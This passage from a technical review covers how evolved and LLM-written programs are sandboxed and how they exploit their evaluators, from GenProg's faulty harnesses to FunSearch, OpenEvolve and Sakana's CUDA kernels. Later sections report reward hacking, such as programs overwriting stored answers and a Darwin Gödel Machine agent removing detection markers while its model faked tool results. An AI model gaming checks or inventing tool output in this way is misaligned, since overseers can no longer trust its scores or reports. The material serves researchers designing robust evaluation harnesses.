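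Nordin's machine-code system removed the interpreter and relied on careful breeding for safety. In Nordin's patent, *Computer implemented machine learning method and system*, a candidate is an array of integers, each of which is also a valid processor instruction. A C program modifies the array as data, then calls it as a function. The candidate therefore runs in the harness's own process, so a single bad instruction could end the whole search.

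Three rules keep the code valid. Mutation and crossover can produce only valid instructions, they can't change the header and footer around the evolved part, and they can't change the return instruction, which hands control back to the harness. Without a return instruction, the processor would try to execute whatever came next in memory.

On the Sun computers that Nordin mostly used, every instruction was 32 bits long, the size of one integer. Crossover could therefore exchange whole integers without cutting an instruction in half. Intel processors have instructions of different lengths, so a cut at an arbitrary byte can land inside one and change the meaning of everything after it. The genetic operators must track where each instruction begins and need a list of valid instructions for each type of processor.

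A valid instruction can still be unsafe. For example, it could store a number at a calculated address that belongs to the harness. Nordin's system is safe to the extent that its permitted instructions stay within the processor's registers, but this restriction also limits what the candidates can do. Dividing by zero remains a problem, because on an Intel processor it raises an error instead of returning a number.

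Nordin later helped develop nearly the opposite method. In *Brute-Force Approach to Automatic Induction of Machine Code on CISC Architectures*, Kühling, Wolff and Nordin (2002) put no constraints on mutation or crossover, which worked "blindly on the binaries in memory". (CISC processors, such as Intel's, have large, varied instruction sets.) They enclosed the resulting code and trapped the errors it caused. This kept the operators simple and fast, and let candidate programs use the processor's full instruction set.

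The processor caught the faults. When a program tries to execute an invalid instruction or use memory it isn't allowed to access, a modern processor stops it and reports the error to the operating system. Linux then sends the program a signal, which ends it by default, but a harness can install a routine that receives the signal, gives the candidate a bad score and moves on. Kühling and colleagues cite manuals for the Linux kernel and the GNU C library, so they probably used signals this way.

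This method catches only processor errors. An endless loop doesn't cause one, and neither does asking the operating system to delete a file. On 32-bit Linux, a program could make such a request with a two-byte instruction. In random code, any two adjacent bytes have a 1 in 65,536 chance of being that instruction, so about 1.5% of random 1,000-byte programs would contain it. Most of these requests would fail, because the registers must also hold a valid request number and valid arguments. The processor would report no error for any of them, so trapping errors can't stop the few that succeed.

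### Checking Java programs before they run

Michael Orlov and Moshe Sipper wanted to evolve ordinary Java programs, so they could not limit the programs to a small set of safe instructions. Their system, FINCH, breeds Java bytecode, the instructions that a Java compiler produces for a simulated processor called the Java virtual machine. It checks each proposed crossover and allows only those that will produce valid bytecode.

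In *Flight of the FINCH through the Java Wilderness*, Orlov and Sipper (2011) explain that they edited bytecode instead of source code because a program can follow Java's formal grammar and still fail to compile. The grammar specifies where brackets and keywords may go, but not which variables exist or what types of value they hold. Bytecode has simpler rules, which software can check directly.

Before replacing one piece of bytecode with another, FINCH compares how the two use the stack, variables and jumps. The new piece must take compatible types of value from the stack and leave compatible types on it. Any variable that the new piece or the later code reads must already have a value of a suitable type. No jump may lead into the piece being removed or out of the piece being inserted.

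Orlov and Sipper illustrate this with a function that calculates factorials. It sets a variable, ans, to 1, and if n is above zero it replaces ans with n times the factorial of n − 1. FINCH may replace the recursive call with ans, since each puts one integer on the stack. The new function runs, but it returns n for any positive n instead of computing the factorial. FINCH would not remove the instructions that first set ans to 1, because the function would then return a variable with no value when n = 0.

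FINCH picks two pieces at random and tries again if they don't match, up to 1,000 times. In one experiment it typically averaged 16 to 24 retries, so about 4% to 6% of random picks were compatible. The checks are fast, and Orlov and Sipper found that crossover without the checks was at least ten times slower because so many offspring could not run.

The Java virtual machine also verifies bytecode when loading it, but neither check detects endless loops. FINCH handles these by inserting a call to a counter before every backward jump and every method call, and the counter raises an exception after a set number of steps. An endless loop has to jump back or call something, so it always reaches the limit. Orlov and Sipper preferred this to a time limit partly because a time limit would have required running each candidate in its own thread, and forcibly killing a Java thread can damage the rest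 of the application. Like GenProg's cap on processor time, the counter would not stop a candidate that sleeps.

FINCH has no protected functions. Orlov and Sipper say it doesn't need them because Java's exception handling deals with failures. Java does raise an exception for integer division by zero, but their formulas used floating-point numbers, for which it returns infinity or NaN ("not a number"). Checking whether NaN is less than or greater than a number always gives false. FINCH required all errors to be below 0.01, so a formula that returned NaN would not count as a solution. A harness that rejected only errors above 0.01 would have accepted it.

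The checks also don't detect whether a valid program is harmful. Java's deletion call works on any file object, so crossover could swap in a file the programmer didn't intend and every type would still match. FINCH's test problems, such as fitting polynomials and playing tic-tac-toe, gave it no files to delete. Orlov and Sipper wrote that a sandbox was "still necessary" for Java programs in general.

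### Running everything in a virtual machine

The 2010 assembly work by Schulte and colleagues placed almost no restrictions on the code. Candidates that failed to assemble or link got a score of zero, and the rest ran. Collom (2014) points out in *Applying Genetic Programming to Bytecode and Assembly* that the population therefore included many non-working programs that FINCH would have rejected.

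To protect their computers, Schulte and colleagues ran the candidates in a virtual machine, software that imitates a whole computer with its own operating system. If a candidate destroys that operating system, the researcher can delete the virtual machine and start a new copy.

Linux's security measures routinely stopped candidates that caused stack smashing. One widely used defence places a known number in memory just before the address to which a function will return. If the number has changed when the function finishes, something has probably overwritten the address too, and the program is stopped. Schulte and colleagues say that relying on such protections to remove bad candidates is a standard part of evolutionary methods, and cite the work by Kühling, Wolff and Nordin.

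Some candidates kept running after attempts to stop them. A Unix program can ignore the ordinary termination signal but not the kill signal. Programs often replace the default response to the termination signal with a routine that saves their work before closing. If a mutation breaks that routine, a time limit that sends only the termination signal may fail to end the program. Schulte and colleagues don't report which signals they used or how they finally stopped these programs, though shutting down the virtual machine would have stopped them.

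The virtual machine kept stalls during compilation away from the host, but the search still needed the eight-second limit to get past them.

The runaway candidates that led Schulte and colleagues to drop atris and flex show a more serious gap in the isolation, since the virtual machine separated candidates from the host but not from the tests or from one another. Starting a new copy of the virtual machine for each candidate would help with leftover damage, but would require starting an operating system thousands of times. Schulte and colleagues acknowledged that their tests were more complex to set up than those in the earlier work on C programs.

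A year before these results, Orlov and Sipper had doubted that unrestricted crossover and mutation, with errors trapped afterwards, could cope with the huge number of possible Java programs. Schulte and colleagues did repair a small Java program with unrestricted operators, as well as larger programs in x86 assembly. But they started from programs that almost worked, and some of their repairs needed only one swap of two instructions. FINCH's task was harder, since in several experiments it started from a deliberately bad program.

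### How improvement tools isolate candidates now

Genetic improvement applies this kind of search to existing software, often to make it faster. Magpie, a tool that Aymeric Blot released in 2022, can edit programs in different languages. According to Langdon, it runs candidates in separate processes by default, so that the operating system protects the harness's memory, and ends any that run too long. Separate processes are much lighter than a virtual machine but leave the harness's files exposed.

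Langdon used Magpie to speed up GPengine's interpreter, so the interpreter was the program being evolved. Its code contained no file operations or calls to the operating system, which limited the possible harm. But early candidates wrote to position −1 of an array, just before its first element, which C++ doesn't forbid.

Langdon's remedy was to put guards around the memory that the harness passed to each candidate. It used mprotect, a Linux function that sets access rights for blocks of 4,096 bytes:

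1. The harness starts each array at the beginning of a block and places a forbidden block on either side. Any attempt to read or write there crashes the candidate.
2. It makes the program being interpreted and the division table read-only.
3. The registers have to remain writable and don't fill their block, so the harness fills the unused bytes with a fixed pattern.
4. After each run, it checks whether the pattern has changed. If it has, the candidate gets no score.

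Langdon calls this "good enough" and lists several gaps. The harness can't detect a candidate that only reads the unused bytes. In a table, a wrong column number may point to another valid cell and cause no error. A large enough mistake can also skip past the forbidden block into unprotected memory.

In the second set of runs, Magpie tried an average of about 68,000 new versions per run. About 44% did not compile, 33% failed when run and 23% passed every test. Magpie edits a tree representation of the code, which prevents most syntax errors, but about 80% of the compilation errors came from names that did not exist at that point in the program. This supports Orlov and Sipper's argument that following a language's grammar isn't enough.

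None of the candidates timed out. The guards may have helped prevent timeouts, since a loop that keeps moving through memory soon reaches a forbidden block and crashes.

A candidate can also pass and still contain a hidden crash. In earlier work, Langdon found candidates that ran reliably but crashed after recompilation with different settings. In some cases a mutation had created an undefined result, and the compiler's optimiser had removed the faulty code. The harness now first compiles and runs each candidate without the main optimisation setting, and recompiles it with that setting only if no error appears. This process produced a correct interpreter that was about 2% faster.

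Mutation testing tools, which make small deliberate changes to a program to check whether its tests detect them, face the same problem. *Mull it over* (2019) describes Mull, which runs each test in a separate child process. The child exits with code 227 if the test ran to the end, whether it passed or failed, and with code 239 if it ran out of time. Mull can therefore detect a program that quits early with code 0, which GenProg's PHP harness accepted as a pass. However, Mull's parent and child processes share some memory, so a stray write there could reach the parent.

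Researchers have also used genetic improvement on code for graphics processors. Such code can't open files or start processes by itself, but it can overwrite the graphics processor's memory or keep the processor busy indefinitely. In Nvidia's CUDA, after an illegal memory access, the process that launched the code normally can't use the graphics processor again until that process restarts. If the harness launches candidates from its own process, one bad candidate can stop the evaluation of all the others. Launching each candidate from a separate process avoids this.

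Newer sandboxes give ordinary software some of the protection that an interpreter provides. *Steps towards an Ecology for the Internet* (2025), which proposes letting deployed software mutate, points to WebAssembly, a portable code format common in browsers and cloud services. A WebAssembly program has its own memory and can call only the outside functions that its host provides. A harness could compile C candidates to this format and give them no function for deleting files. Candidates that need files or a network would still need some access, which they could misuse.

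The table lists the methods from the most restrictive to the least, followed by the additions that Magpie and Langdon made to ordinary processes.

| Method | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Closure and protected operations | Failures such as division by zero | Overflow; formulas that exploit the protected result |
| Interpreter with its own instruction set | Access to the host's files, processes and network | Errors in the interpreter; endless loops unless it counts steps |
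| Restricted machine code (Nordin) | Invalid instructions; a missing return | Harmful but valid instructions, if the permitted set includes any |
| FINCH's bytecode checks and step counter | Invalid bytecode; endless loops | Sleeping; valid calls that do harm |
| Unrestricted machine code with trapped errors | Illegal instructions and forbidden memory access | Endless loops; legal requests to the operating system |
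| Virtual machine | Damage to the host | Damage to tests and other candidates inside it; network traffic unless blocked |
| Separate processes with time limits | Direct damage to the harness's memory; stalls | Damage to files and other processes under the same account |
| Guarded memory (Langdon) | Most stray writes near the protected arrays | Wrong positions within an array; jumps past the guards |

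## What protects the score once the host machine is safe?

A virtual machine protects the researchers' computer, but a candidate program running inside it could still delete a file of expected answers if the file is also stored inside. The score is safe only if the candidate can't reach the answers, the code that compares its output with them, or the verdict, so it matters whether these are inside or outside the virtual machine.

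### One harness drawn two ways

Suppose a harness tests sorting programs in a virtual machine, with 3 1 2 as the input and 1 2 3 as the expected output. In one design, the host copies the candidate program, the input, the expected output and a comparison script into the virtual machine. The script runs the candidate, compares its output with the expected output and sends "pass" or "fail" to the host, which records the result.

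In the other design, the virtual machine holds only the candidate and the input. The host compares the candidate's output with the expected output, which never leaves the host.

| What the candidate does | Comparison inside | Comparison outside |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts correctly | Pass | Pass |
| Prints 3 1 2 and overwrites the expected output to match | Pass | Fail |
| Opens the file of expected output and prints its contents | Pass | Fail |
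| Kills the comparison script and sends "pass" to the host | Pass | Fail |
| Prints 1 2 3 whatever the input | Pass | Pass |

The host computer is equally safe in both designs. Deleting the virtual machine after each run would not fix the first design, because the host has recorded the false pass by then. The candidate in the last row passes under both designs, and detecting it would require testing it on a second input.

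Real software makes the outside comparison harder. A host can test a web server by sending it requests and checking the pages that come back. The PHP interpreter is harder to test because its test script is also a PHP program. The host would need a sound copy of PHP to run the script, and would give the candidate interpreter only the small program whose output the script checks. Many test suites run a program and judge it in the same script, so someone has to separate the two steps first.

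### Three programs that should fail every test

A protected comparison is still useless if it lets any program pass. In his 2013 keynote, Weimer suggested asking, for any test used in program repair, whether the empty program, an infinite loop, or a program that always crashes can pass it.

He gave two short tests to try them on, which are the first two in this table. The other two are added for comparison.

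| Test | Empty program | Endless loop | Program that always crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass if it finishes within 10 seconds | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Pass if the output lacks a certain string | Passes | Passes, if the harness stops it and then searches its output | Passes |
| Pass if the exit status is zero | Passes | Fails | Fails, if the harness reads the status correctly |
| Pass if the output is exactly 1 2 3 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

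Most tests that useless programs can pass check that something bad is absent. It is natural to test for a security hole this way, and GenProg's developers did so for the web server lighttpd. Their test sent an attack that tried to retrieve the machine's password file, and Le Goues and colleagues explain that a candidate passed if the file's contents did not come back. A server that never started would therefore pass and earn the ten points for the bug test, although GenProg would not have accepted it as a repair because it would fail the ordinary tests.

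Their test for another server, nullhttpd, was better. It sent the attack and then an ordinary request for the home page, and the candidate passed only if it returned the correct page. All three useless programs fail this test.

Some bad programs pass tests that these three fail. *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming*, the 2009 paper by Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues that introduced GenProg, gives the example of a program that should find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The test for the bug supplies 0 and 55, and the correct answer is 55. A program that just prints the second number passes this test, but for 1071 and 1029 it prints 1029 instead of 21.

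GenProg's sanity check runs the tests on the original program but never shows that an ordinary test can fail. A harness that recorded a pass on every ordinary test, regardless of the result, would get past this check, but Weimer's three programs would expose it.

The sanity check also can't show that a correct program would pass the bug test. For that, the harness needs a version without the bug. Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues had one for each of the 105 defects in their 2012 paper, *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, because they found the defects by searching each project's history for a version that failed a test and a later version that passed it.

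They also kept only tests that gave the same result in at least 100 trials. This would exclude one faulty test on Weimer's slides, which generated a random ID beginning with 999 but, because of a typo, checked that it began with 9996. If the next digit is random, that test passes about one time in ten. Repeated trials would not exclude another of his examples, which passed on any date before December 31, 2012, because it would have passed every trial run in 2011.

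### Rechecking 588 published patches

Le Goues and colleagues wrote in the 2012 study that they had not inspected all 318 distinct patches by hand, and they left a study of patch quality to future work. Qi and colleagues did much of that work in 2015. They downloaded the published patches from GenProg, RSRepair and AE, applied each one, recompiled the program, ran it on the test suite's inputs and compared the outputs with the correct ones. They called a patch plausible if all the outputs were right, and correct if it also removed the defect.

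| | Patches examined | Plausible | Correct | Defects reportedly repaired | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 55 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 24 | 2 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 54 | 3 |

Deciding whether a patch is correct takes judgement, and two of the researchers, Fan Long and Martin Rinard, were developing rival repair systems. But the team wrote a new test to expose each plausible patch it judged incorrect, so others can check those verdicts by running the tests. For RSRepair, the team examined only the first five patches per defect.

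GenProg's 409 incorrect patches fall into three groups that need different remedies. The remedy for the 167 incorrect PHP patches is a test harness whose results the candidate interpreter can't distort.

Another 137 were for the image library libtiff. Of its 78 test scripts, 73 checked only that the image tools ended with status zero, so a tool could produce a wrong image and still pass. Qi and colleagues understood that libtiff's developers had written these scripts. A zero status might be informative after a person makes a small, careful change, because the likely mistake is a crash, but a search that tries thousands of random edits will find ways to end normally with the wrong output. The remedy is to compare the output image, or at least its metadata, with the correct one.

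The last 105 patches gave the right output on every test but were still wrong. One left the compression program gzip unable to decompress ordinary files. Patches for a libtiff defect removed a faulty overflow check and reopened a security hole that could let a remote attacker run code. The tests included an input that the check wrongly rejected, but none that it rightly rejected. Only more tests, or a person reading the patches, could have caught these errors.

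### Kali, which can only delete

Most of the plausible patches amounted to deleting something, so Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It can delete a statement or block, force an "if" condition to be always true or always false, or insert a return that leaves a function early. Kali ranks the program's statements by their likely connection to the failure, takes the top 500, and tries the edits in a fixed order. It uses no population or crossover. For the defects where any of the systems had a plausible patch, it had at most 1,700 patches to try.

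Qi and colleagues ran Kali on all 105 defects with a corrected version of GenProg's harness. Kali found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for three. GenProg's published patches were plausible for 18 defects and correct for two.

Kali serves as a control for the earlier results. If a system that can't add new logic passes the test suites at least as often as a genetic search, then passing them is weak evidence that the genetic search has repaired anything. Kali's three correct patches are consistent with this, since in two of those cases the developers also fixed the bug by deleting an "if" statement.

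Comparing 27 with 18 is a little unfair to GenProg. Its original runs stopped at the first candidate the faulty harness accepted, and some might have gone on to find a plausible patch with a sound harness. The 2015 reruns, which also used stronger tests, don't settle this. Still, nothing in the results suggests GenProg would have done much better than Kali.

Qi and colleagues didn't recommend Kali for repairing software, but they thought its patches could help show where a repair was needed, since many changed the same line or function as the developers' repair.

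### How a sixth test changed a repair

GenProg removed support for POST requests from nullhttpd, which shows how much difference a single test can make. The flaw in nullhttpd was in a function that used the length stated in a POST request without checking it, so an attacker could send a negative length and write outside the memory reserved for the data.

The five ordinary tests requested two normal pages, a missing page, an icon and a directory listing, so the code that handles POST requests ran only during the attack. This gave that code the highest weight for mutation, and deleting it caused no test to fail. The resulting server answered every POST request with an error.

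The sixth test sent a harmless POST request and expected the posted value back. A candidate that had lost its POST code now failed a test. The POST code also now ran during an ordinary test as well as during the attack, so GenProg mutated it much less often. The search then took about ten minutes to find the repair that reroutes POST data instead of rejecting it, and the final patch was five lines long.

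The 2009 paper presents the run without the POST test as a deliberate experiment on the importance of tests. Weimer's slides put it under "GenProg Day 1", which suggests that the team may have run into the problem before studying it. GenProg also removed untested features from other programs. After its repairs, indent, which formats source code, no longer handled C comments, and the game atris ignored players' saved preferences.

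### When deleting a feature is acceptable

Weimer and colleagues defended removing POST as a reasonable quick fix that was safer than the common practice of putting a server into read-only mode after an alarm. Their argument is somewhat persuasive for a server attacked at night with nobody available to repair it.

GenProg closed a security hole in PHP by disabling replacements of a single character in a string. To measure how much this repair disrupted normal use, the team later replayed 12,375 real requests to a university room-booking system that ran on PHP. In their 2025 retrospective, Le Goues and colleagues report that the share of requests whose responses differed by even one byte was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

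The journal paper explains why so little changed. The booking system replaced strings in 28 places, but 11 of those involved longer strings, which still worked, and many of the others rarely ran. A few were meant to make text safe for database queries. These stopped working, but the system stayed safe because it also used another function for the same purpose. The same repair might have opened a new security hole in a different application.

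The retrospective holds that tests are by nature partial, so someone can always construct a program that passes them but fails the full requirement. It also argues that requiring a patch to match the developers' own is probably too strict. For example, GenProg repaired the directory server openldap by deleting a loop that the developers' repair kept. The deletion limited the server to 127 kinds of request tag, but openldap defines only about 30, so the two versions behave identically in practice.

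This is a fair defence of the openldap patch, but it depends on a fact about openldap that was not in any of the tests. The harness could not distinguish that patch from the one that disabled gzip, because both passed. The defence also does not apply to the 304 GenProg patches that gave wrong output on the tests they had supposedly passed.

If tests are always partial, adding more helps only up to a point. In *An Analysis of the Suitability of Test-based Patch Acceptance Criteria*, Zemín, Gutiérrez Brida and colleagues ran GenProg and three other repair tools on small student programs. They then checked the patches against formal specifications, using a tool that searches for inputs on which a program breaks its specification. The repair tools were more likely to accept a false repair than to produce a real one.

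In one set of results, the repair tool used the original tests and found patches for four of 75 faulty programs that were supposed to list the digits of a number. With either 128 or 1,024 more tests, it found patches for two. None of the patches was correct. The 1,024 added tests covered every whole number from −512 to 511, so none used a number with more than three digits. It is unknown whether the two remaining patches failed on longer numbers, but a thousand similar tests can all miss the same fault.

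### Rules for the harness

Five rules follow from these cases. Genetic programming researchers already used some of them, often for other reasons, and the rest are inferences from what went wrong.

**Every run should start from a fresh state.** Le Goues and colleagues describe a system for repairing live web servers that starts each candidate in a sandbox from a saved copy of the program's state, but the harness for the 105 defects rebuilt candidates in one shared directory. The recommendation to restore the whole test folder before each run is an inference from the deleted answer file.

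**Storing the expected answers where the candidate can't read or change them helps protect the score.** This is also an inference, and its closest precedent is the protected code in Eurisko, which was not a genetic programming system. Making the answers read-only isn't enough, because a candidate could still copy them into its output.

**Computing the verdict on the host, outside the sandbox, helps protect the score.** Qi and colleagues made part of this change when they corrected the PHP harness, and they advise checking a program's output instead of its exit status. They did not move the whole comparison to the host.

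**Varying the inputs** can help protect the score. GenProg did this from 2012, mainly to save time. Each time it scored a candidate, it ran all the bug tests and a new random tenth of the ordinary ones. A candidate that fails one of 100 ordinary tests has a 90% chance of passing a sample of ten, but if its descendants keep the fault, the chance of it going undetected in ten samples in a row is about 35%. The samples still come from a fixed set of tests, so they can't reveal a fault that the whole set misses. Random inputs can also favour candidates that misbehave only some of the time, as happened in Avida.

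GenProg reran its top scorers on the full test suite before accepting a repair, which removes candidates that scored well only because of which tests were sampled. But it used the same harness, so a PHP candidate that passed the sample by crashing also passed the full suite by crashing. A separately written harness with tests the search has never used would be a stronger check. This is an inference from the 2015 audit, which did this for patches that were already published.

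The GenProg team did test three repaired programs on new inputs, sending them 100,000 randomly generated requests and ten variants of each attack. None of the programs failed a request that it had handled before the repair. The PHP repair that had disabled single-character replacement also passed this check, because random requests are a good way to find crashes but a poor way to detect a missing feature.

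## What have programs written by language models done to their evaluators?

Programs written by language models have skipped nearly all of their task, ignored a memory budget, overwritten a correct answer stored in memory and deleted log entries their scorer relied on. Evolved programs did similar things long before. The two most detailed studies mainly found misspecified fitness functions. Several other cases are harder to label because the program and its harness shared a file or a block of memory.

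### How LLM-driven search works

GenProg makes a new candidate by deleting, swapping or copying statements at random. In LLM-driven search, a language model writes the change. AlphaEvolve and its open-source counterpart OpenEvolve follow roughly these steps, according to *ThetaEvolve* (2025) and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026):

1. A person writes an evaluator, a description of the problem and a starting program. Two comments in the program mark the start and end of the part the model may change.
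2. The system runs the starting program and stores it in an archive with its score.
3. It picks a parent from the archive and puts the parent's code into a prompt, along with some other high-scoring programs as examples.
4. The model replies with an edit, such as a passage to find in the parent and the text that should replace it.
5. The harness applies the edit, runs the new program and scores it.
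6. The system adds programs that score well enough to the archive and returns to step 3.

The earlier programs take up much of the prompt. Oved and colleagues found that generating one new candidate took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word), compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for a program that the model wrote from the task description alone.

GenProg could only rearrange statements already in the faulty program, but a language model can write any code, which gives candidates more ways to interfere with their harness. The model's training data includes many test suites, so it may recognise a harness that nobody has described to it. Some systems also let the model read the evaluator's code. According to *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, the risk of exploits is most acute when the model can both inspect and modify the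 evaluator.

Exploits can also spread between unrelated programs when a language model writes the code. In genetic programming, a child gets code only from its parents, but a language model's prompt may include several unrelated programs, so the model can take a trick that one of them used to inflate its score and build it into another.

### Changed answers and redefined lists

Alex Novikov, who worked on FunSearch, described several exploits to Dharna and colleagues. FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system of this kind, used a language model to write short functions that build mathematical objects, and ran each function to score the result. In one case, a program found the correct answer in memory and replaced it with one that was easier to match. This is manipulation, like the deletion of GenProg's answer file. Novikov gives no code or date for this exploit.

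Other programs changed their input arguments or global variables. In Python, a function that receives a list can alter the caller's list. Suppose a harness passes in [3, 1, 2] and later checks that the output is sorted and contains the same numbers as that list. A function that empties the list and returns it passes both checks. This too is manipulation, because a harness that kept its own copy of [3, 1, 2] would reject the empty output.

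Some FunSearch programs only exploited misspecified fitness functions by producing odd outputs, such as complex numbers where the scorer was written for ordinary ones, or a set of identical vectors.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how mathematicians use AlphaEvolve, quotes a user who recalls that the system created a new type of list and "updated the meaning of length". When Python measures an object's length, it runs code that belongs to the object, so a scorer that rewards long lists would get whatever length the program was written to report. The program changed only its own output, but that output contained code that the scorer ran. If the harness had first converted the output to plain text, the false length would have disappeared. The example counts as manipulation if outputs are supposed to be plain data, and as a misspecified fitness function if they can be any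 object.

When the evaluator is itself a language model, ordinary text can mislead it. Dharna and colleagues describe ACES, a system in which one model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. The aim was to fill an archive with puzzles covering every combination of skills. In a test that started with three puzzles, the first model began adding comments that attributed skills such as tree traversal to simple, unrelated code. The second model labelled the puzzles with those skills, and the archive filled up with mislabelled puzzles. An identical labeller would have made the same mistake, so this was a misspecified fitness function. The researchers fixed the problem by showing the labeller only the code.

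### Cache policies that discarded nothing

The most detailed account of such exploits comes from Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*. A language model's KV cache stores numbers for every token of the prompt so that the model doesn't have to process the prompt again for each new word. For a long prompt, the cache can take up more memory than the model itself. To find better ways to save memory, the researchers used OpenEvolve to search for programs that choose which tokens to keep and which to discard.

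Suppose a program must keep the best two of six tokens. It calls a library function that returns all six positions, reordered so that the best two come last, and then takes the last two. In two of four runs, an edit removed the instruction that takes the last two. The programs then returned every position, and the evaluator kept every token because it never checked how many positions it had received.

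Both programs were supposed to discard 88% of the cache, yet each scored 95.6 on a test of finding information in long texts. The researchers became suspicious because the score with nothing discarded was 95.7. After they restored the missing instruction, the programs scored 68.2 and 27.0, both below the 70.6 scored by the best existing method they tested.

This was a misspecified fitness function. The programs had no effect on the evaluator, and any copy of it would have given them the same score. The exploit didn't require a language model, since a genetic search that deletes small pieces of code could have found it. The edit may just have been a mistake that scored well.

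The second exploit came from a longer run of 1,500 steps. This time the researchers had placed the selection code outside the two comments that mark the editable part. At step 1,073 the best program scored 90.7 while discarding 83% of the cache, close to the 91.2 scored by the best policy the project had produced. At step 1,264 a new program scored 95.6. An edit had rewritten the selection code and left out the same short instruction. The search did not keep the valid program from step 1,073.

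The researchers had assumed that OpenEvolve enforced the markers, but it applied edits anywhere in the file. A comment in the program described the selection code as outside the editable part, but OpenEvolve's default instructions asked the model to improve the program and did not mention the markers. An earlier edit in the same run had cut a locked data structure from 22 fields to five. This suggests that the model was editing the whole file rather than singling out the code that limited its score.

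The label for this second exploit is disputable. If everything in the file is part of the candidate, the program again exploited a misspecified fitness function, because it returned too many positions and the evaluator accepted them. If the locked code is part of the harness, the edit was manipulation, because running the rest of the program with the original selection code would remove the false score. The second reading fits what the researchers intended, but OpenEvolve did nothing to separate the locked code from the rest of the file. A check on the number of positions would have caught both exploits.

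### How often the best program was an exploit

The genetic programming literature contains almost no figures on how often exploits occurred. Oved and colleagues provide some for LLM-driven search in their October 2026 comparison of search strategies. They ran three search methods 40 times each on five tasks and checked whether the best program from each run had performed the task. Three of the five scorers accepted programs that skipped most of the task.

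| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs whose best program did this |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling database transactions | 3 of 300 transactions scheduled | 3 of 120 |
| Planning data transfers | None of the required data sent | 2 of 113 |
| Planning data transfers | False network prices | 2 of 113 |
| Scheduling requests to a language model | 2% of requests answered | 22 of 120 |
| Packing circles in a square | No exploit found | 0 of 120 |
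| Placing points in a triangle | No exploit found | 0 of 120 |

These are all misspecified fitness functions. The scorers for the last two tasks checked the programs' outputs. The triangle scorer, for example, rejected any answer unless it placed every point inside the triangle. The results on these two tasks suggest that such checks work, although the tasks also differ from the others in other ways.

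Even a rate of 3 in 120 matters, because researchers usually report the best program from many runs. If each run has a 2.5% chance of ending in an exploit, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 40 runs will end in one. An exploit that scores five times the baseline then becomes the published result.

Exploits could also spread widely within a run. In the worst transaction scheduling run, the 69 top-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates reached its score. Selection and copying from the prompt could both have contributed, but the counts don't separate their effects.

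How often programs exploit their evaluator may also depend on the model. When Oved and colleagues repeated the transaction task with Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of GPT-5 mini, none of the 118 best programs they checked used the exploit. If the rate were still 2.5%, that would happen by chance about 5% of the time, so the evidence for a difference between the models is fairly weak. But three of the Gemini programs for data transfers gave false prices.

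### Sakana's CUDA kernels

In February 2025 the company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined evolutionary search with language models to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. Sakana reported kernels 10 to 100 times faster than standard ones, but outsiders could not reproduce the gains. The company then acknowledged that some kernels had got past the correctness check through "a memory exploit in the evaluation code". The technology site Hackster quotes this statement in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). (The newsletter Import AI (2025) attributes the same words to a Twitter user who had examined the kernels.)

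The quoted statement does not explain the exploit, but one way it could work is through leftover memory. The harness might compute the correct answer, release the memory that holds it, and then give the same memory to the kernel for its output. A kernel that does nothing would then appear to produce the correct answer almost instantly.

If the kernels actively bypassed the check, this was manipulation. The label is less clear if they only benefited from leftover memory, because their output would match the correct answer and a second scorer would accept it too. But the kernels would fail if they ran where memory had never held the answer, so manipulation is still the better label, even though a kernel could do this by accident.

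Sakana's follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), describes "cheating" kernels that passed the checks of KernelBench, a standard benchmark, and recorded false speedups of 50 to 120 times. The paper introduces a stricter benchmark in response.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine's missing markers

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the candidates are coding agents, programs that use a language model and tools to edit software. Each agent modifies its own code to produce the next. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes its developers' attempt to stop agents from inventing tool results. The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out a test command and a list of passed tests as plain text, without running anything, when its prompt became very long.

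To detect this, the developers had the agent's code add markers to the log whenever a tool really ran. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent scored up to one point for showing no sign of imitation, and up to two if it also used tools in every call to the model.

In a run of 150 steps, one agent reached 1.67 by legitimate means, for example by deleting invented results from its text. Another reached the perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications. It had replaced the code that wrote the markers with a different logging format, despite instructions not to change the markers. The model still invented tool results, but the detector no longer found any markers.

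This is manipulation if the marker code belongs to the harness. It should, since its only purpose was to supply evidence for the score, but the developers had put it inside the program they asked the agent to rewrite. An identical detector reading the same log would also have given a perfect score, so by the working test used for the sorting programs, the case looks like a misspecified fitness function. The new code carried the comment "Use structured format instead of text markers", which a programmer might also write when tidying up. The edit broke an explicit instruction, but it doesn't show that the model meant to defeat the detector.

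The developers hid the detector's code from the agents. They found that such exploits were more frequent when the code was visible, but they give no counts. In their main experiments, they included the private tests in the prompt of a separate model that suggested improvements. They read the logs and modifications and saw no sign that agents had hard-coded the answers. Access to the tests may make exploits more likely, but it doesn't always produce them.

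The Darwin Gödel Machine's normal rule for picking parents also limits how much a false score can help an agent spread. An agent's selection weight levels off as its score rises, and falls with each working child it produces. If neither has children yet, an agent that falsely scores 90% has a weight of 0.98, compared with 0.50 for an agent at 50%. After one working child, the first agent's weight drops to 0.49. Agents with perfect scores can't be parents.

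### The AI Scientist's time limit

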